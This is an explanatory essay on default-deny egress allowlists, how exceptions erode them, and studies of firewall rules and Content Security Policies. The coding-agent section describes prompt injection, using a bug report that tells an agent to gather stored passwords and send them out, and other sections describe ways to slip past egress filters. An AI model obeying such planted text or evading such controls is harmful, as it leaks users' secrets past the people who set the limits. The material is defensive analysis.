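# Default-deny egress allowlists in practice and how exceptions erode them

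## How a default-deny egress allowlist works

A default-deny egress allowlist blocks all traffic leaving a machine or network (egress) except connections to destinations on a list. Organisations use it around payment systems, production servers and, more recently, AI systems that run commands. It limits the harm once something inside has gone wrong. For example, malicious software on a server has trouble fetching instructions or sending stolen files to its operator if it can connect only to a payment processor and an update server.

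How much an allowlist protects depends on how narrow it stays. When software changes and something people need no longer loads, they ask for an exception, meaning a destination, user or system that administrators add to the policy or exempt from it. Erosion is the gradual loss of protection that happens when the list grows with each request and never shrinks. The list may end up permitting most of what an intruder would want.

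### One request, permitted or refused

*How to Allowlist Egress by Hostname*, a Barking Iguana blog post written with a language model's help, has an impossible date, February 2029. The post is not an authority on policy, but its packet-by-packet example is sound enough to follow. In it, a server in a company's cloud network runs a command to fetch code from github.com.

The server first needs a numerical IP address, because packets travel to addresses, not names. It gets one by querying a resolver, a machine that answers Domain Name System (DNS) lookups. It then sends an opening packet to that address on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. The company's routing tables send the packet, like all internet-bound traffic, through a firewall. The packet contains an address and a port but no host name, so if the firewall's rules concern host names, it has to let the opening exchange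 proceed.

The connecting server then sends a message to set up encryption under Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind https addresses. The message includes the host name in readable form in the Server Name Indication (SNI) field. The firewall compares that name with its rules in order, finds a matching entry for github.com, and allows the rest of the connection.

When the same server tries to reach evil.example.com, no entry matches, so the last rule applies and denies the connection. The firewall logs the time, source, destination, domain name and rule. Depending on its configuration, it either resets the connection, which gives the program an immediate error, or silently discards the packets, which leaves the program waiting until it times out. In either case, the user has no direct sign that a policy caused the failure.

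Some organisations instead use a forward proxy, a server that makes outside connections on behalf of the programs inside. An administrator configures each program to send the proxy a request naming the destination host and port. The proxy checks the name against the list and either opens the connection or returns an error. A firewall must also block direct outbound connections from those programs, because they would otherwise bypass the list. As a result, software that doesn't use the proxy fails to connect even when its destination is on the list.

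### What each enforcement point can read

An entry can be only as narrow as the part of the request that the enforcement point is able to read.

| Where the check happens | What it reads | Narrowest entry | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packet firewall | IP addresses, protocol, port | One address and port | Addresses change, and unrelated sites share them |
| DNS filter | The name in a lookup | One host name | No effect on a program that already has the address |
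| Firewall that reads the TLS handshake | Address, port and the host name in the SNI field | One host name and port | Accounts and pages on that host look alike |
| Forward proxy without decryption | Host name and port in the program's request | One host name and port | The same |
| Proxy that decrypts | Full web address, method and content | One path and method on one host | Every machine must trust the proxy's certificate |

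Address rules work well for a partner with a single fixed server but badly for large internet services. Tigera's *Egress access controls* gives Google as an example. The page documents a product that filters traffic in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running packaged applications across many machines. An application that calls Google's programming interface connects to one address after another, and Tigera describes trying to list them all as endless. Tigera has a reason to stress this difficulty, because it charges for the version of its product that accepts domain names, but the difficulty is real. An administrator who can only use addresses must either keep updating the list or allow a large range that includes unrelated machines.

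Host names solve that problem, but an entry for github.com covers every repository on GitHub, including those that belong to strangers. GitHub is a shared destination, meaning a permitted domain where outsiders can also hold accounts, publish or receive data. Wildcard entries are even broader. Tigera's sample policy permits *.twilio.com, which covers every subdomain of twilio.com, including any that its owner creates later. Small syntax mistakes can also let in unintended domains. Barking Iguana's rule for GitHub checks only whether the host name ends in "github.com", so it would also allow evilgithub.com.

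The program that opens a connection fills in the SNI field, so a malicious program can write a permitted name there while connecting to a different address, unless the firewall checks that the name and address match. A newer extension, Encrypted Client Hello, hides the field from the firewall. DNS filtering is even easier to avoid, because a program can include the destination address in its code or send its lookup over an encrypted connection to an outside resolver.

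A proxy can read a request's path and method only if it decrypts the traffic. To do this, it presents its own certificate in place of the destination's, reads the request, and opens a second encrypted connection to the destination. An allowlist entry can then permit downloads from one repository and refuse uploads to every other. But administrators have to install the proxy's certificate on every machine, some programs stop working because they accept only the certificate they expect, and everyone's traffic is unencrypted inside the proxy. In Barking Iguana's scenario, the compliance team rules out decryption from the start, so an entry can be no narrower than a host name.

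### Why outbound traffic was left open

Most networks did not start with default-deny for outbound traffic. Organisations first installed firewalls at the network edge to detect and stop outside intruders, according to a bulletin from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2009). As a result, firewalls existed to "keep the bad guys out", and internal users and devices were trusted, according to an older practitioner paper from the SANS Institute, a security training body. Organisations that did filter outbound traffic were more likely to block particular services, such as instant messaging and file sharing, than to deny everything by default.

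Product defaults followed the same assumption. *Ingress Filtering*, a page in the manual for the free firewall pfSense, says the software blocks all unrequested inbound traffic when first installed but includes a rule that allows all outbound traffic from the internal network. It says nearly all similar products have the outbound rule "because it is what most people expect", and does not defend the rule as good practice. Netgate's current edition of the page keeps the passage. Kubernetes, a much younger system, also permits all outbound traffic until someone writes a policy, according to Tigera.

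The pfSense developers also give three reasons why administrators leave the default alone, based on their experience with many organisations' firewalls. Each new application may need another opening, which adds administrative work. Some administrators don't fully know what is happening on their network and hesitate to break things. In other workplaces, office politics makes filtering impossible. The developers don't count how often each reason applies, but none of the three is a lack of technology.

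In one reported case, a firewall was receiving 50 to 60 megabits per second from its internal network but passing less than 1 megabit per second to the internet. The administrator discovered by accident that a compromised machine inside the network was taking part in a flood attack on a gambling website. The firewall was discarding all the attack traffic because the outbound rules did not permit its combination of protocol and port.

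For a network that has never filtered outbound traffic, pfSense offers two ways to begin. One is to "allow what is known, block the rest, and work through the fallout". The other is to log all outbound traffic first and build the rules from the logs. Tigera's paid products support a variant of the second method, in which administrators preview a deny rule against live traffic before enforcing it. Logging reduces the fallout, but a month of logs can miss a connection that a program makes only once a quarter.

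Even the first draft of a policy contains openings that someone judged unavoidable. Tigera's sample default-deny policy leaves out three groups of system components because blocking them could bring down the cluster. The pfSense starter list goes further and allows web traffic on ports 80 and 443 from every internal machine to any destination. It limits outgoing mail to the mail server and DNS queries to the internal DNS servers, and it denies everything else. This policy is formally default-deny and would stop a good deal of crude malware, but a program could still send files to an unknown web server. Knowing which destinations an organisation's policy allows is therefore more useful than knowing whether the policy is default-deny.

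### The life of an exception

Suppose a finance team's reporting tool stops working because its maker has moved some files to a new host name. The finance team bears the burden first. Somebody has to work out that the firewall is the cause, perhaps by persuading an administrator to search the log of refused connections. The team then has to file a ticket naming a destination it may never have heard of, since the host name is inside software that another company wrote.

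An approver, often on a security team, has to decide whether the destination is safe and the need is genuine. This takes time, and the approver will be on record as responsible if someone later moves data out through the new opening. But refusing the request keeps a colleague from working that day. An administrator then writes the rule and decides how broad to make it. A narrow rule that lets one server reach one host name on one port takes more investigation and is more likely to break when the vendor changes something, which would mean another ticket. A wildcard for the vendor's whole domain takes a minute to write and will probably keep working.

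Once the tool runs again, the finance team has no reason to think about the ticket. The rule should be deleted when it is no longer needed, but someone must first learn that the team has dropped the tool, find the rule, and make sure that nothing else now relies on it. The firewall's administrators have to do all of this work, and they get the blame if the deletion breaks something. Deleting the rule slightly reduces the organisation's chance of a damaging breach, but nobody will notice that benefit on the day.

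### What NIST and PCI DSS require

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) is a catalogue from which US federal agencies and many other organisations select their safeguards. Its control SC-7 covers the boundary between a system and the outside, and numbered enhancements add stricter requirements. Enhancement 5 reads: "Deny network communications traffic by default and allow network communications traffic by exception". According to NIST's commentary, the rule covers both inbound and outbound traffic and is meant to allow only connections that are "essential and approved". The organisation chooses whether to apply it at its managed boundary points or for particular systems.

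Enhancement 4 covers exceptions. An organisation must document each exception to its traffic policy with "a supporting mission or business need and duration of that need". It must also review the exceptions, at a frequency it chooses, and remove those no longer supported by an explicit need. The placement is a little awkward because enhancement 4 concerns external telecommunications services and the traffic policy at their interfaces, while enhancement 5 contains nothing about recording or ending exceptions. Open Security Architecture, an online catalogue of controls, lists enhancement 4 for moderate- and high-impact systems, so neither duty may apply to a low-impact system unless its owner adopts the enhancement.

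This wording dates from 2020 and is still current. NIST's list of changes for the catalogue's 27 August 2025 update does not include SC-7.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, applies to businesses that handle payment card data. Requirement 1.3.2 restricts traffic leaving the part of the network where that data sits to what is necessary, with all other traffic "specifically denied". Requirement 1.2.5 calls for approval and a defined business need for every permitted service, protocol and port. As good practice, the Council recommends that the approvers be independent of the people who manage the configuration. Changes to connections and rules go through formal change control under requirement 1.2.2. Requirement 1.2.7 calls for a review of the configuration at least every six months, and the assessor then checks that the business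 has removed or updated anything that no longer has a justification. The Council still treated this version, 4.0.1, as current when it invited comments in June and July 2026 to begin work on the next one.

NIST calls for an exception's duration to be recorded from the first day but sets no review interval. PCI DSS does set one, but these requirements don't call for an end date, so a business can comply while every exception stays open until somebody challenges it at a review. Both texts give less attention to how broad an exception can be. Requirement 1.2.5 covers services, protocols and ports, so "HTTPS, approved, needed for business" could describe access to the whole web. Only the word "necessary" in requirement 1.3.2 weighs against that reading. The Council also suggests restricting destination addresses, but only in guidance. None of these provisions limits wildcard entries or shared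 destinations.

### Why coding agents get the same control

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits code and runs commands with limited supervision. If a developer asks it to fix a bug, the agent might read the bug report, search the documentation, install a software package and run the tests. Along the way it reads a lot of text written by strangers. The agent's language model receives that text through the same channel as the developer's instructions and cannot reliably distinguish the two.

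An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material the agent will read so that the agent follows them. For example, the attacker might write in a bug report that the agent should collect the passwords stored on the machine and send them to a web address. If the agent complies, it uses whatever access the developer gave it, and its commands may look like ordinary work.

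An egress allowlist blocks the last step of an attack, exfiltration, which is the movement of data to a party who should not have it, as long as the attacker's address is not on the list. It does not prevent the agent from being misled. The pfSense developers apply the same reasoning to a compromised office computer, where the program is infected rather than misled. However, the agent needs code hosts, package registries and documentation sites to do its job, and an attacker can open an account on several of these as easily as the developer can.

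## Why exceptions would be expected to accumulate

In the finance team's case, particular people lost a working day to the block, while the new entry only slightly raised the whole organisation's chance of a later breach. This difference makes approvers more inclined to say yes.

Approving the request may still be right. Suppose blocking the tool costs the finance team $2,000 a day, and the new entry adds one chance in 10,000 per year of a breach costing $1 million. The expected cost of the entry is $100 a year, so the approver should say yes. Three years later the team has dropped the tool, so the entry brings no benefit but still has the same expected cost. To delete it, an administrator would have to spend a morning checking and risk breaking another system, for a saving of $100 a year that she would never see. She will probably leave it alone. On these figures, the list fills up with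 entries nobody needs even though every approval was sensible.

People who run firewalls describe much the same pattern. An undated Silicon UK trade article says that 200 to 300 rules once seemed excessive, but many firewalls now have hundreds or thousands because operations staff added rules to meet business requests and neglected to remove old ones. *Old firewall rules never die but they should*, a blog post by the hardware seller NetworkTigers, adds that engineers open wide address ranges during outages to rule out the firewall as the cause, intending to tighten the rules later but rarely doing so. These are trade impressions rather than measurements, but they fit the incentives.

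### Three accounts of the pressure

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large commercial organisations about why they did or didn't follow security policies. Their decisions depended on the drawbacks and benefits of compliance for themselves, and on what they thought these were for the organisation. The researchers proposed that managers treat employees' willingness to comply as a limited budget that security measures use up.

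Sasse's slides, *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, list physical and mental effort, delay, failed tasks and having to start again as burdens that use up this budget. She adds that the burden people perceive matters more than the burden an observer could measure, and that it accumulates from one task to the next. Past a certain threshold, people try to get around further demands, as Herley (2016) summarises the idea in *More is Not the Answer*. A blocked website might push someone who has already spent the morning resetting passwords past that threshold.

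The compliance budget is the only one of the three accounts that comes from computer security, though not from research on firewalls. The tasks that Sasse lists from the interviews are passwords, encryption and software patches, which employees can often skip or postpone. They can't ignore a refused connection. Someone whose patience has run out has to request an exception, give up the task or find another way out of the network. The compliance budget therefore explains why requests arrive and sound urgent. It explains much less about why administrators leave old entries in place. Seventeen interviews can show that a motive exists, but not how common it is. A larger follow-up, *Comply or die is dead*, analysed the reasons given by 126 employees and also pointed to a perceived conflict between security and productive work.

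Herley was writing mostly about consumers, who spend their own time on security and also receive the benefit. Inside a company, a finance analyst can lose a whole day to a block but receive only a small share of the protection, so she has reason to object even to a block that is good for the company overall.

Jens Rasmussen, who had worked on control and safety systems for hazardous process plants, pictured work in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) as movement inside a space with three boundaries, beyond which the business fails economically, the workload becomes unacceptable, or the work is no longer safe. Managers push for efficiency, which moves work away from economic failure. Workers look for easier ways to do the job, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures push work towards the safety boundary. People constantly try small variations in how they work, and the two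 pressures turn what would otherwise be random movement into a steady migration.

Layers of protection make the migration harder to notice. Rasmussen observed that in a system with several defences, a local violation of one "has no immediate, visible effect". His example was the Zeebrugge ferry disaster. People in different parts of the shipping business had made separate decisions about loading, passenger numbers, berths and schedules to save time or money, and none of them could see the combined effect on the ship's stability.

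The reasoning applies fairly well to egress allowlists, because an allowlist is normally one defence among several. An administrator who adds a wildcard entry sees no harm, because other controls are still working. A colleague who loosens one of those controls may be assuming that the allowlist is narrow. But an overly broad allowlist does no damage until an intruder uses it, whereas an unstable ferry can capsize in ordinary use. Administrators therefore get even less warning than ferry operators do, so a list could remain on the wrong side of the boundary for years.

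*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned the account into a computer simulation, which reproduced the drift in various scenarios. This is evidence that the argument is internally consistent, but not that real organisations behave this way.

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Investigators found no culprit in nearly two years. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), US Army officer Scott Snook explained the shootdown partly by practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". When a shortcut works, people repeat it, and the repetition makes it seem legitimate.

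A firewall team's written procedure might require engineers to investigate each destination and permit only the host name a program needs. A wildcard entry gets the program running sooner. After a year without trouble, using wildcards could become the team's usual way of handling tickets. The written procedure would still be the same, so an auditor who read only that document would find nothing wrong.

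Snook's account rests on one case, and other researchers have explained that case differently. In *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident*, Leveson, Allen and Storey applied a model that attributes accidents to inadequate control over safety at each level of an organisation. The two explanations are compatible, but we can't tell from one accident which would predict the next. Neither Snook nor Rasmussen studied computer networks, so their accounts apply to allowlists only by analogy.

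### Four routes of erosion

New entries are the easiest route to see. Someone requests a destination, an administrator adds it, and the list gets longer.

An administrator can also broaden an existing entry by replacing a host name with a wildcard, one source machine with a whole department, or one port with all ports. If an administrator replaces a vendor's twelve host names with a single wildcard, the list becomes eleven entries shorter but permits more than before.

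Permitted destinations can change hands or change use while the list stays the same. If a company lets a domain name lapse, a stranger can register it and receive any traffic the allowlist still lets through. A documentation site may start accepting uploads from the public. Websites face a similar problem with Content Security Policy, which lets a site list the sources from which a visitor's browser may load scripts and other material. The web page *Deployed CSP Analysis* quotes research on the security effects of expired domains and typing errors in those lists.

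The shift of applications to web ports is a larger example of this. Many older policies allowed outbound traffic on ports 80 and 443 so that staff could read web pages. File storage, chat, remote-control tools and APIs have since moved onto port 443, so a rule meant for browsing now allows them too, without anyone having requested an exception. *Rasmussen and practical drift*, an explainer on the safety literature, makes the general point that the boundary of safe performance can move and that new technology can narrow the margin.

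Finally, an organisation can exempt people, systems or traffic from the rule. It might exempt a director's laptop because he complains, or a build server because its failures hold up every release. Tigera's sample policy excludes three groups of system components from the start. These exemptions don't change the allowlist itself, so a reviewer who reads only the list won't learn which machines are exempt.

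### How fast a list could grow

The length of an allowlist depends heavily on how quickly administrators remove entries. Suppose a list starts with 40 entries and gains 5.4 a month, and administrators remove a fixed share *r* of the list each month. Next month's length is then (1 − *r*) times this month's length, plus 5.4. The length stops changing when removals equal additions, at 5.4 ÷ *r* entries.

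| Removals each month | Entries after two years | Long-run length |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 170 | No limit |
| 3 entries | About 98 | No limit |
| 2% of the list | About 128 | 270 |
| 10% of the list | About 53 | 54 |

Keeping the list at 40 entries would require removing 13.5% of them each month. The row with three removals a month may be the most realistic, because a reviewer has a fixed number of hours however long the list gets. After two years, that list is shorter than the one losing 2% a month, but a little more than six years after the start it becomes the longer of the two, and it keeps growing. A review can therefore look effective for years without stopping the growth.

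The length of an allowlist is a poor measure of the protection it gives. An intruder who wants to move data out needs only one shared destination that will accept it. If each entry independently has a 2% chance of being such a destination, the chance that a list of *n* entries contains none is 0.98ⁿ, or about 45% for 40 entries and 13% for 100. Deleting 46 of those 100 entries at random would raise the chance to only 34%, while deleting the right two might remove every such destination. Even a list whose only entry is a public code host could be wide enough for the theft.

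Real entries aren't independent, because a team that uses a code host often uses a package registry and a file-sharing service as well. Some lists will therefore have several usable destinations and others none. The calculation also suggests why approvers might become more lenient over time. Once a list includes one destination where an intruder could leave stolen files, a second adds little risk of exfiltration, so the approver has less reason to refuse it.

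### Reasons to doubt the prediction

Requests for exceptions may become rare after the first weeks of blocking, because most of the software an organisation depends on will have triggered a block by then. After that, only new tools and vendors' changes should produce tickets. The list could therefore grow quickly and then level off, even if nobody ever deleted an entry.

Some organisations do delete entries, through expiry dates, recertification or an occasional clear-out. *Ruling the Rules*, a study of the rules that intrusion-detection systems use to raise alerts, found that security teams never modified most rules and deleted only a fraction, except for periodic purges in some sets. Those rules detect traffic rather than permit it, so the finding applies only loosely to allowlists. But an allowlist purged in the same way would grow for long periods and then shrink suddenly, so its length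 on any given day would depend heavily on when it was last purged.

Breaches and near misses also work against the accumulation of exceptions. According to *Rasmussen and practical drift*, major accidents tend to increase safety margins, but only temporarily. Rasmussen thought safety campaigns likewise work only while the pressure is continuous. Approvers' incentives can change too. At a bank that expects an audit, an approver may fear blame for a breach more than colleagues' complaints, and so refuse more requests. Staff may then turn to workarounds, which a count of exceptions would miss.

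A more basic objection is that change isn't necessarily decay. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker points out that departures from procedure may precede safe outcomes as often as accidents, and that investigators notice them only after something has gone wrong. His colleague in the field Erik Hollnagel argues that the usual result is "a drift to success", in which people gradually learn to handle uncertainty. This is a serious objection for allowlists. If a first draft omitted a connection that payroll makes once a quarter, adding it corrects a mistake. The addition counts as erosion only if the entry is broader than payroll needs or remains after payroll stops needing it.

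### What data would settle it

The best evidence would be dated copies of an organisation's complete egress policy, from the day it began blocking through the next several years. Researchers would also need the exception tickets, the traffic logs and the record of exempt machines, and they would have to establish who controls each destination and whether outsiders can receive data there. A single copy of the policy can't show whether the list grew or was long from the start. Comparing old and new lists from different companies is only a little better, because the companies with the oldest firewalls may also be the largest.

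The hypothesis would gain support if, as the policies aged, a growing share of their entries had no traffic or no current owner, wildcards replaced single host names, and shared destinations that an intruder could use or exempt machines became more common. It would lose support if additions declined after the first months, removals kept pace with lapsed needs, and the number of ways out for an intruder stayed about the same. A longer list alone wouldn't support the hypothesis, because the organisation may just be using more outside services.

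The same records could test whether this asymmetry causes exceptions to accumulate. If so, administrators would approve most requests quickly, write their broadest entries during outages, and delete very little except around audits and incidents. Steady deletion at other times would count against this explanation.

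## What measurements of real rule sets and allowlists show

Nobody seems to have published dated copies of many organisations' complete egress policies, which would be the best evidence of whether allowlists erode. Companies keep their firewall rules secret because the rules would show attackers where the openings are. Researchers have therefore measured single copies of a few private rule sets or studied public allowlists of other kinds.

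### Two samples of corporate firewalls

In *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (2004), Avishai Wool, a computer scientist at Tel Aviv University, counted errors in 37 rule sets from 2000 and 2001. The rule sets came from companies in telecommunications, finance, energy and other industries, and from some research laboratories and security consultancies. All of them ran on Check Point's FireWall-1. They averaged 144 rules, and the largest had 2,671. Wool knew of no earlier study that had quantified such errors.

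He didn't know what each company wanted its policy to allow, or which machines were desktops and which were web servers. So he judged the rules as an outside auditor would, counting only breaches of well-established industry guidelines. His list had 12 possible errors, such as letting any service in from the internet. Nine of the 12 appeared in more than half of the firewalls.

In *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors* (2010), Wool enlarged the sample to 84 rule sets from 2003 to 2005, 54 from Check Point firewalls and 30 from Cisco's PIX firewalls. Eight of the original errors could occur only on Check Point products, so he drew up a new list of 36 that applied to both brands, nine of which concern outbound traffic. He counted each kind of error once, however many rules contained it.

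Wool also tested whether complicated rule sets have more errors. In the first study, he measured complexity by adding the number of rules, the number of network objects (named addresses or groups of addresses that the rules refer to) and the number of possible pairs of network interfaces. Cisco firewalls store their rules differently, so the second study used a measure with one formula for each brand:

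- Check Point: complexity = (rules × interfaces) + objects
- Cisco PIX: complexity = lines in the configuration file − 50

The subtraction allows for standard lines that have little to do with filtering. Across both brands, Wool found roughly 8 × log₁₀(complexity) − 10 errors per firewall. For example, a Check Point firewall with 79 rules, four interfaces and 572 objects has a complexity of 888, so the formula predicts about 14 errors. Doubling the complexity adds about 2.4 errors, whatever the starting complexity.

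Some of this relationship is arithmetic, because a set of 600 rules has more chances than a set of 60 to contain at least one bad rule of each kind, even if its administrators are equally careful with every rule. Wool's explanation is that complex rule sets are too difficult for administrators to manage. He recommends putting a new part of the network behind its own small firewall instead of adding more rules to the main one.

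### What those firewalls let out

The first study had one item specifically about outbound traffic, a rule that lets internal machines connect to any destination, and it was one of the two most frequent errors. Wool took it for granted that staff could reach the whole internet, but he was concerned that "any destination" also included the company's own public-facing servers, which usually sat on a separate part of the network, and that such a rule often gave those servers a way back into the internal network. He called it probably the most subjective error on the list, because an administrator can make such a rule safe by adding others.

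The second study has more to say about egress.

| What the rules allowed | Share of the 84 firewalls |
|---|---|
| Outgoing mail sent directly from more than 256 internal addresses | Over 80% |
| Outbound peer-to-peer file sharing | Over 60% |
| Any service to any destination, from at least one source | Over 60% |

For comparison, 42% of the firewalls allowed inbound access to the Windows file-sharing services that several internet worms had used to spread. Wool concluded that the outbound rules looked worse. A rule allowing any outbound service ranked sixth among the 36 errors, ahead of some that he found on more than 45% of firewalls.

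In *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited*, a 2009 technical report on the same data, Wool concedes that letting many machines send mail directly may be appropriate in a small company without its own mail server. The "any service to any destination" row includes rules that cover a whole office and rules that cover one administrator's laptop, and Wool counted both even if other rules limited the damage.

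A more important limitation is that none of the nine outbound errors concerns ordinary web traffic. They cover mail, chat, file sharing and very wide ranges of ports. A firewall that let every desktop reach every website could therefore have had no outbound errors. The results show that many of these companies had weak control over which services could send traffic out of their networks, but not how many restricted web destinations. A company that let file-sharing programs out probably had no narrow list of permitted websites, however.

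Wool admits that his samples may be biased towards bad firewalls. The first set came from organisations willing to pay an outside company for an audit. The second came from users of AlgoSec's Firewall Analyzer, and Wool mentions anecdotal evidence that some of them already felt their rules had become too complex to manage. He was also AlgoSec's cofounder and chief technology officer, so he had a commercial interest in finding that firewalls need analysis. He defends the results by pointing out that they match his colleagues' experience and that worms such as Blaster spread widely, though a well-configured firewall would have blocked them. The spread of these worms is decent evidence about inbound rules but not much evidence about outbound ones.

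Neither study followed a firewall over time. The "trends" in the second title come from comparing the two studies, which covered different firewalls and used different lists of errors. Wool noticed that firewalls running on Sun computers had more errors than the others, and he suspected that they had longer histories and more administrators. That would fit the idea that rule sets get worse with age, but he doesn't report how old any of the rule sets were.

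He also found that firewalls running newer versions of Check Point's software, which had improved default settings, had fewer errors, with an average of 7.17 against 9.63 for older versions. An organisation that upgraded without rewriting its policy kept all its old, insecure rules, because the new defaults applied only to new policies. In the second sample, where he counted only errors in rules that administrators had written themselves, the software version made no significant difference.

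### More recent counts

In a 2025 press release, FireMon said that 30% of the firewall rules in its data were unused and that 62.6% had no owner or documentation. More than 10% were redundant or could never take effect because an earlier rule covered the same traffic. FireMon sells software for managing and cleaning up firewall rules, and the data came from new customers, mostly large enterprises and companies in regulated industries. People often buy such software because they know their rules are messy, so this sample probably has the same bias as Wool's. The figures also cover rules in general, not just outbound ones.

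There are other reasons to treat the numbers as rough. A page on FireMon's website gives the share of rules without an owner or documentation as 6%, which looks like a misprint for 62.6%. Security MEA's *FireMon Reveals 58% of Firewalls Fail High Severity Compliance Checks* reports what appears to be a later edition, with 69% of rules unused and 45% lacking an owner or documentation. The share of unused rules more than doubled between the two editions while documentation improved, which more likely reflects a change of customers or method than a change in the same firewalls.

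Readers could easily mistake a difference between the two editions' samples for drift. A single edition shows how permissive firewalls are, but not whether they started that way. An unused rule is somewhat better evidence of accumulation, since someone presumably needed it once, although some apparently unused rules may serve an annual job. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine makes the same complaint about one-time benchmarks and predicts that a cleaned-up set of firewalls will fill up again within a year, which repeated measurements could test.

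Allowing traffic out can also open a way in. *Beyond the Horizon*, by Deng, Pu and colleagues, studies one way this happens with firewalls that judge each packet without tracking connections. To let staff browse the web through such a firewall, an administrator might write one rule that lets requests out to port 80 and another that lets replies in from port 80. The second rule also admits any traffic an attacker sends from port 80 on his own machine.

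The researchers scanned the internet for 15 commonly attacked services, sending probes from port 80 or port 53, which DNS uses. They found more than two million otherwise unreachable services across 15,837 separately run networks. They couldn't read the firewall rules, and a typing mistake can create the same hole, so it is unknown how many of these services were exposed by rules meant to allow browsing. They ran decoy machines for four months and saw no sign of attackers exploiting the weakness on a large scale. The study measured inbound exposure and did not measure how many destinations those networks could reach.

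### Cloud permissions

Cloud customers usually filter traffic with security groups, which are sets of rules that act as a firewall around individual virtual machines. No large study seems to have measured how open the outbound rules in these groups are. Researchers have published several measurements of related settings, but these are useful mainly as analogies.

*Exploring Security Practices in Infrastructure as Code* (2023) ran automated checks on public projects that describe cloud systems in configuration files. About 23% of the checks failed in projects for Amazon's cloud, 36% for Google's and 41% for Microsoft's. These totals combine many kinds of security settings, and unusually open outbound rules would be only a small part of them. Public projects also include demonstrations and student work that no company runs.

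*Stratosphere* (2023) tracked a different control over time: the permissions on cloud storage buckets, which are folders that customers can make private or open to the public. Among Amazon's public buckets whose permission settings were readable, 13% let strangers add or delete files. The share of vulnerable buckets fell in 2017 and 2018, around the time Amazon launched a service for spotting exposed data and published a series of articles on bucket security. The share began to rise again within a year and was higher in 2020, despite further security features. The rise could have happened without anyone loosening an existing bucket, because many new customers were arriving as cloud services became easier to use.

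*Permissions on the Loose* (2026), a study of 3,363 serverless applications, describes how a policy can become too broad without anyone editing it. Serverless applications run as small functions on a cloud provider's machines, and each function needs its own permissions. A developer may grant the narrowest permission available, but if the provider later divides it into several narrower ones, the old permission covers more than the function needs. These permissions control what a program may do inside the cloud, not where it may connect, but something similar would happen to an egress allowlist if a vendor that had run everything on one host gave each of its services a separate host name.

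### An allowlist that anyone can read

A Content Security Policy (CSP) is a website's list of permitted sources for browsers to follow. It is mainly a defence against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker inserts code into a page and other visitors' browsers run it. Because a site sends its CSP to every visitor, researchers can collect many more CSPs than firewall rule sets.

For *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (2016), Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and two Google colleagues extracted policies from a Google search index of about 106 billion pages. About 1.7 million hosts had a policy, but many used identical ones, leaving 26,011 distinct policies. Of these, 22,425 were in force and tried to restrict scripts. The researchers also singled out 2,437 stricter policies that had none of the most obvious weaknesses.

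| | Policies restricting scripts | Stricter policies |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed any script written into the page itself | 87.63% | None |
| Allowed scripts from any host | 21.48% | None |
| Listed at least one host known to be unsafe | 79.17% | 41.65% |
| Attackers could bypass by some route | 94.68% | 51.05% |

The third row bears most directly on allowlists. Some hosts offer data wrapped in a call to a function whose name the requester can choose. An attacker who has inserted text into a page can request that data and put code where the function name should go. The browser runs the code because it came from a permitted host. Other hosts store copies of AngularJS, a popular library that an attacker can use to run code in a similar way. Neither practice is dangerous in itself, so the host's owner has little reason to stop. The researchers automated only some of the known tricks, so they regard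 their percentages as minimums.

The median policy listed 12 hosts, and the longest had 512. Very short lists were fairly safe, but Weichselbaum and colleagues could bypass 94.8% of the policies with 12 entries. Almost 70% of policies included a wildcard for some host's subdomains. The ten hosts most useful to an attacker were enough to bypass 68% of policies. Removing or fixing those ten would have helped very little, because most lists had several exploitable hosts, and an attacker could still have bypassed 66% through the others.

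### Ten thousand websites from 2012 to 2018

The Google study examined pages collected over about 20 days, so it has the same limitation as the firewall samples. Roth, Barron and colleagues followed policies over time in *Complex Security Policy?* (2020). They used the Internet Archive, which stores old copies of web pages, to collect the policies of 10,000 consistently popular sites from 2012 to 2018. They looked for one copy of each site per day and carried the previous policy forward when a day was missing.

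At least 1,233 of the sites enforced a CSP for a day or more. In the last month, 1,032 did, but only 421 of them were trying to restrict scripts. About 90% of those 421 still allowed any script written into the page, about the same share as in the Google study. Few sites had adopted the newer features that would have let them avoid this. In 2018, for example, only 5% of the policies that restricted scripts used nonces, one-time codes that mark a script as genuine.

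The median list length stayed fairly stable, while the longest lists grew each year until some had more than 200 entries. The stable median counts against the simplest prediction of erosion, in which every list expands, but it could also reflect changes in the sample. The number of sites restricting scripts rose from 27 in 2014 to 478 in 2018, so most of the lists in the later years were new and could have held the median down while older ones grew. Sites that abandoned their lists also dropped out of the sample, and those with unmanageable lists may have been the most likely to do so. From 2017, the hosts on the lists were less popular on average than before, which Roth and colleagues consider a bad sign because popular sites tend to have better security.

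Individual histories avoid the problem of a changing sample, but there are only a few of them. In November 2014, Airbnb began testing a list of 17 script sources in a mode that reports violations without blocking anything. By late March 2015 the list had 21. The next day Airbnb permitted every host with an encrypted connection, which in practice meant almost any site. It began enforcing this policy in May, switched it off eight days later, and turned it back on after another two weeks. Over the next two and a half years, Airbnb changed the policy 222 times to keep track of scripts in its own pages, while still permitting scripts from any encrypted host. It enforced a limited list in January 2018, abandoned it after three days, and restored one in March. The final list had 33 sites.

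In 2015, a single broad entry in Airbnb's list permitted the whole encrypted web, which made the other 21 entries irrelevant. The list later changed to 33 named sites, which is much narrower. A count of entries would have missed the effect of the broad entry and the direction of the later change. Pinterest's list went from 15 sites in 2014 to 23 in 2017 and continued to grow after that, because older browsers couldn't use the newer protection Pinterest had adopted. GitHub started with five entries in 2013, moved its scripts onto its own domains, and had only one entry from late 2015 through the end of the study. Long-term growth is therefore avoidable, at least for a company with GitHub's staff and control over its own software.

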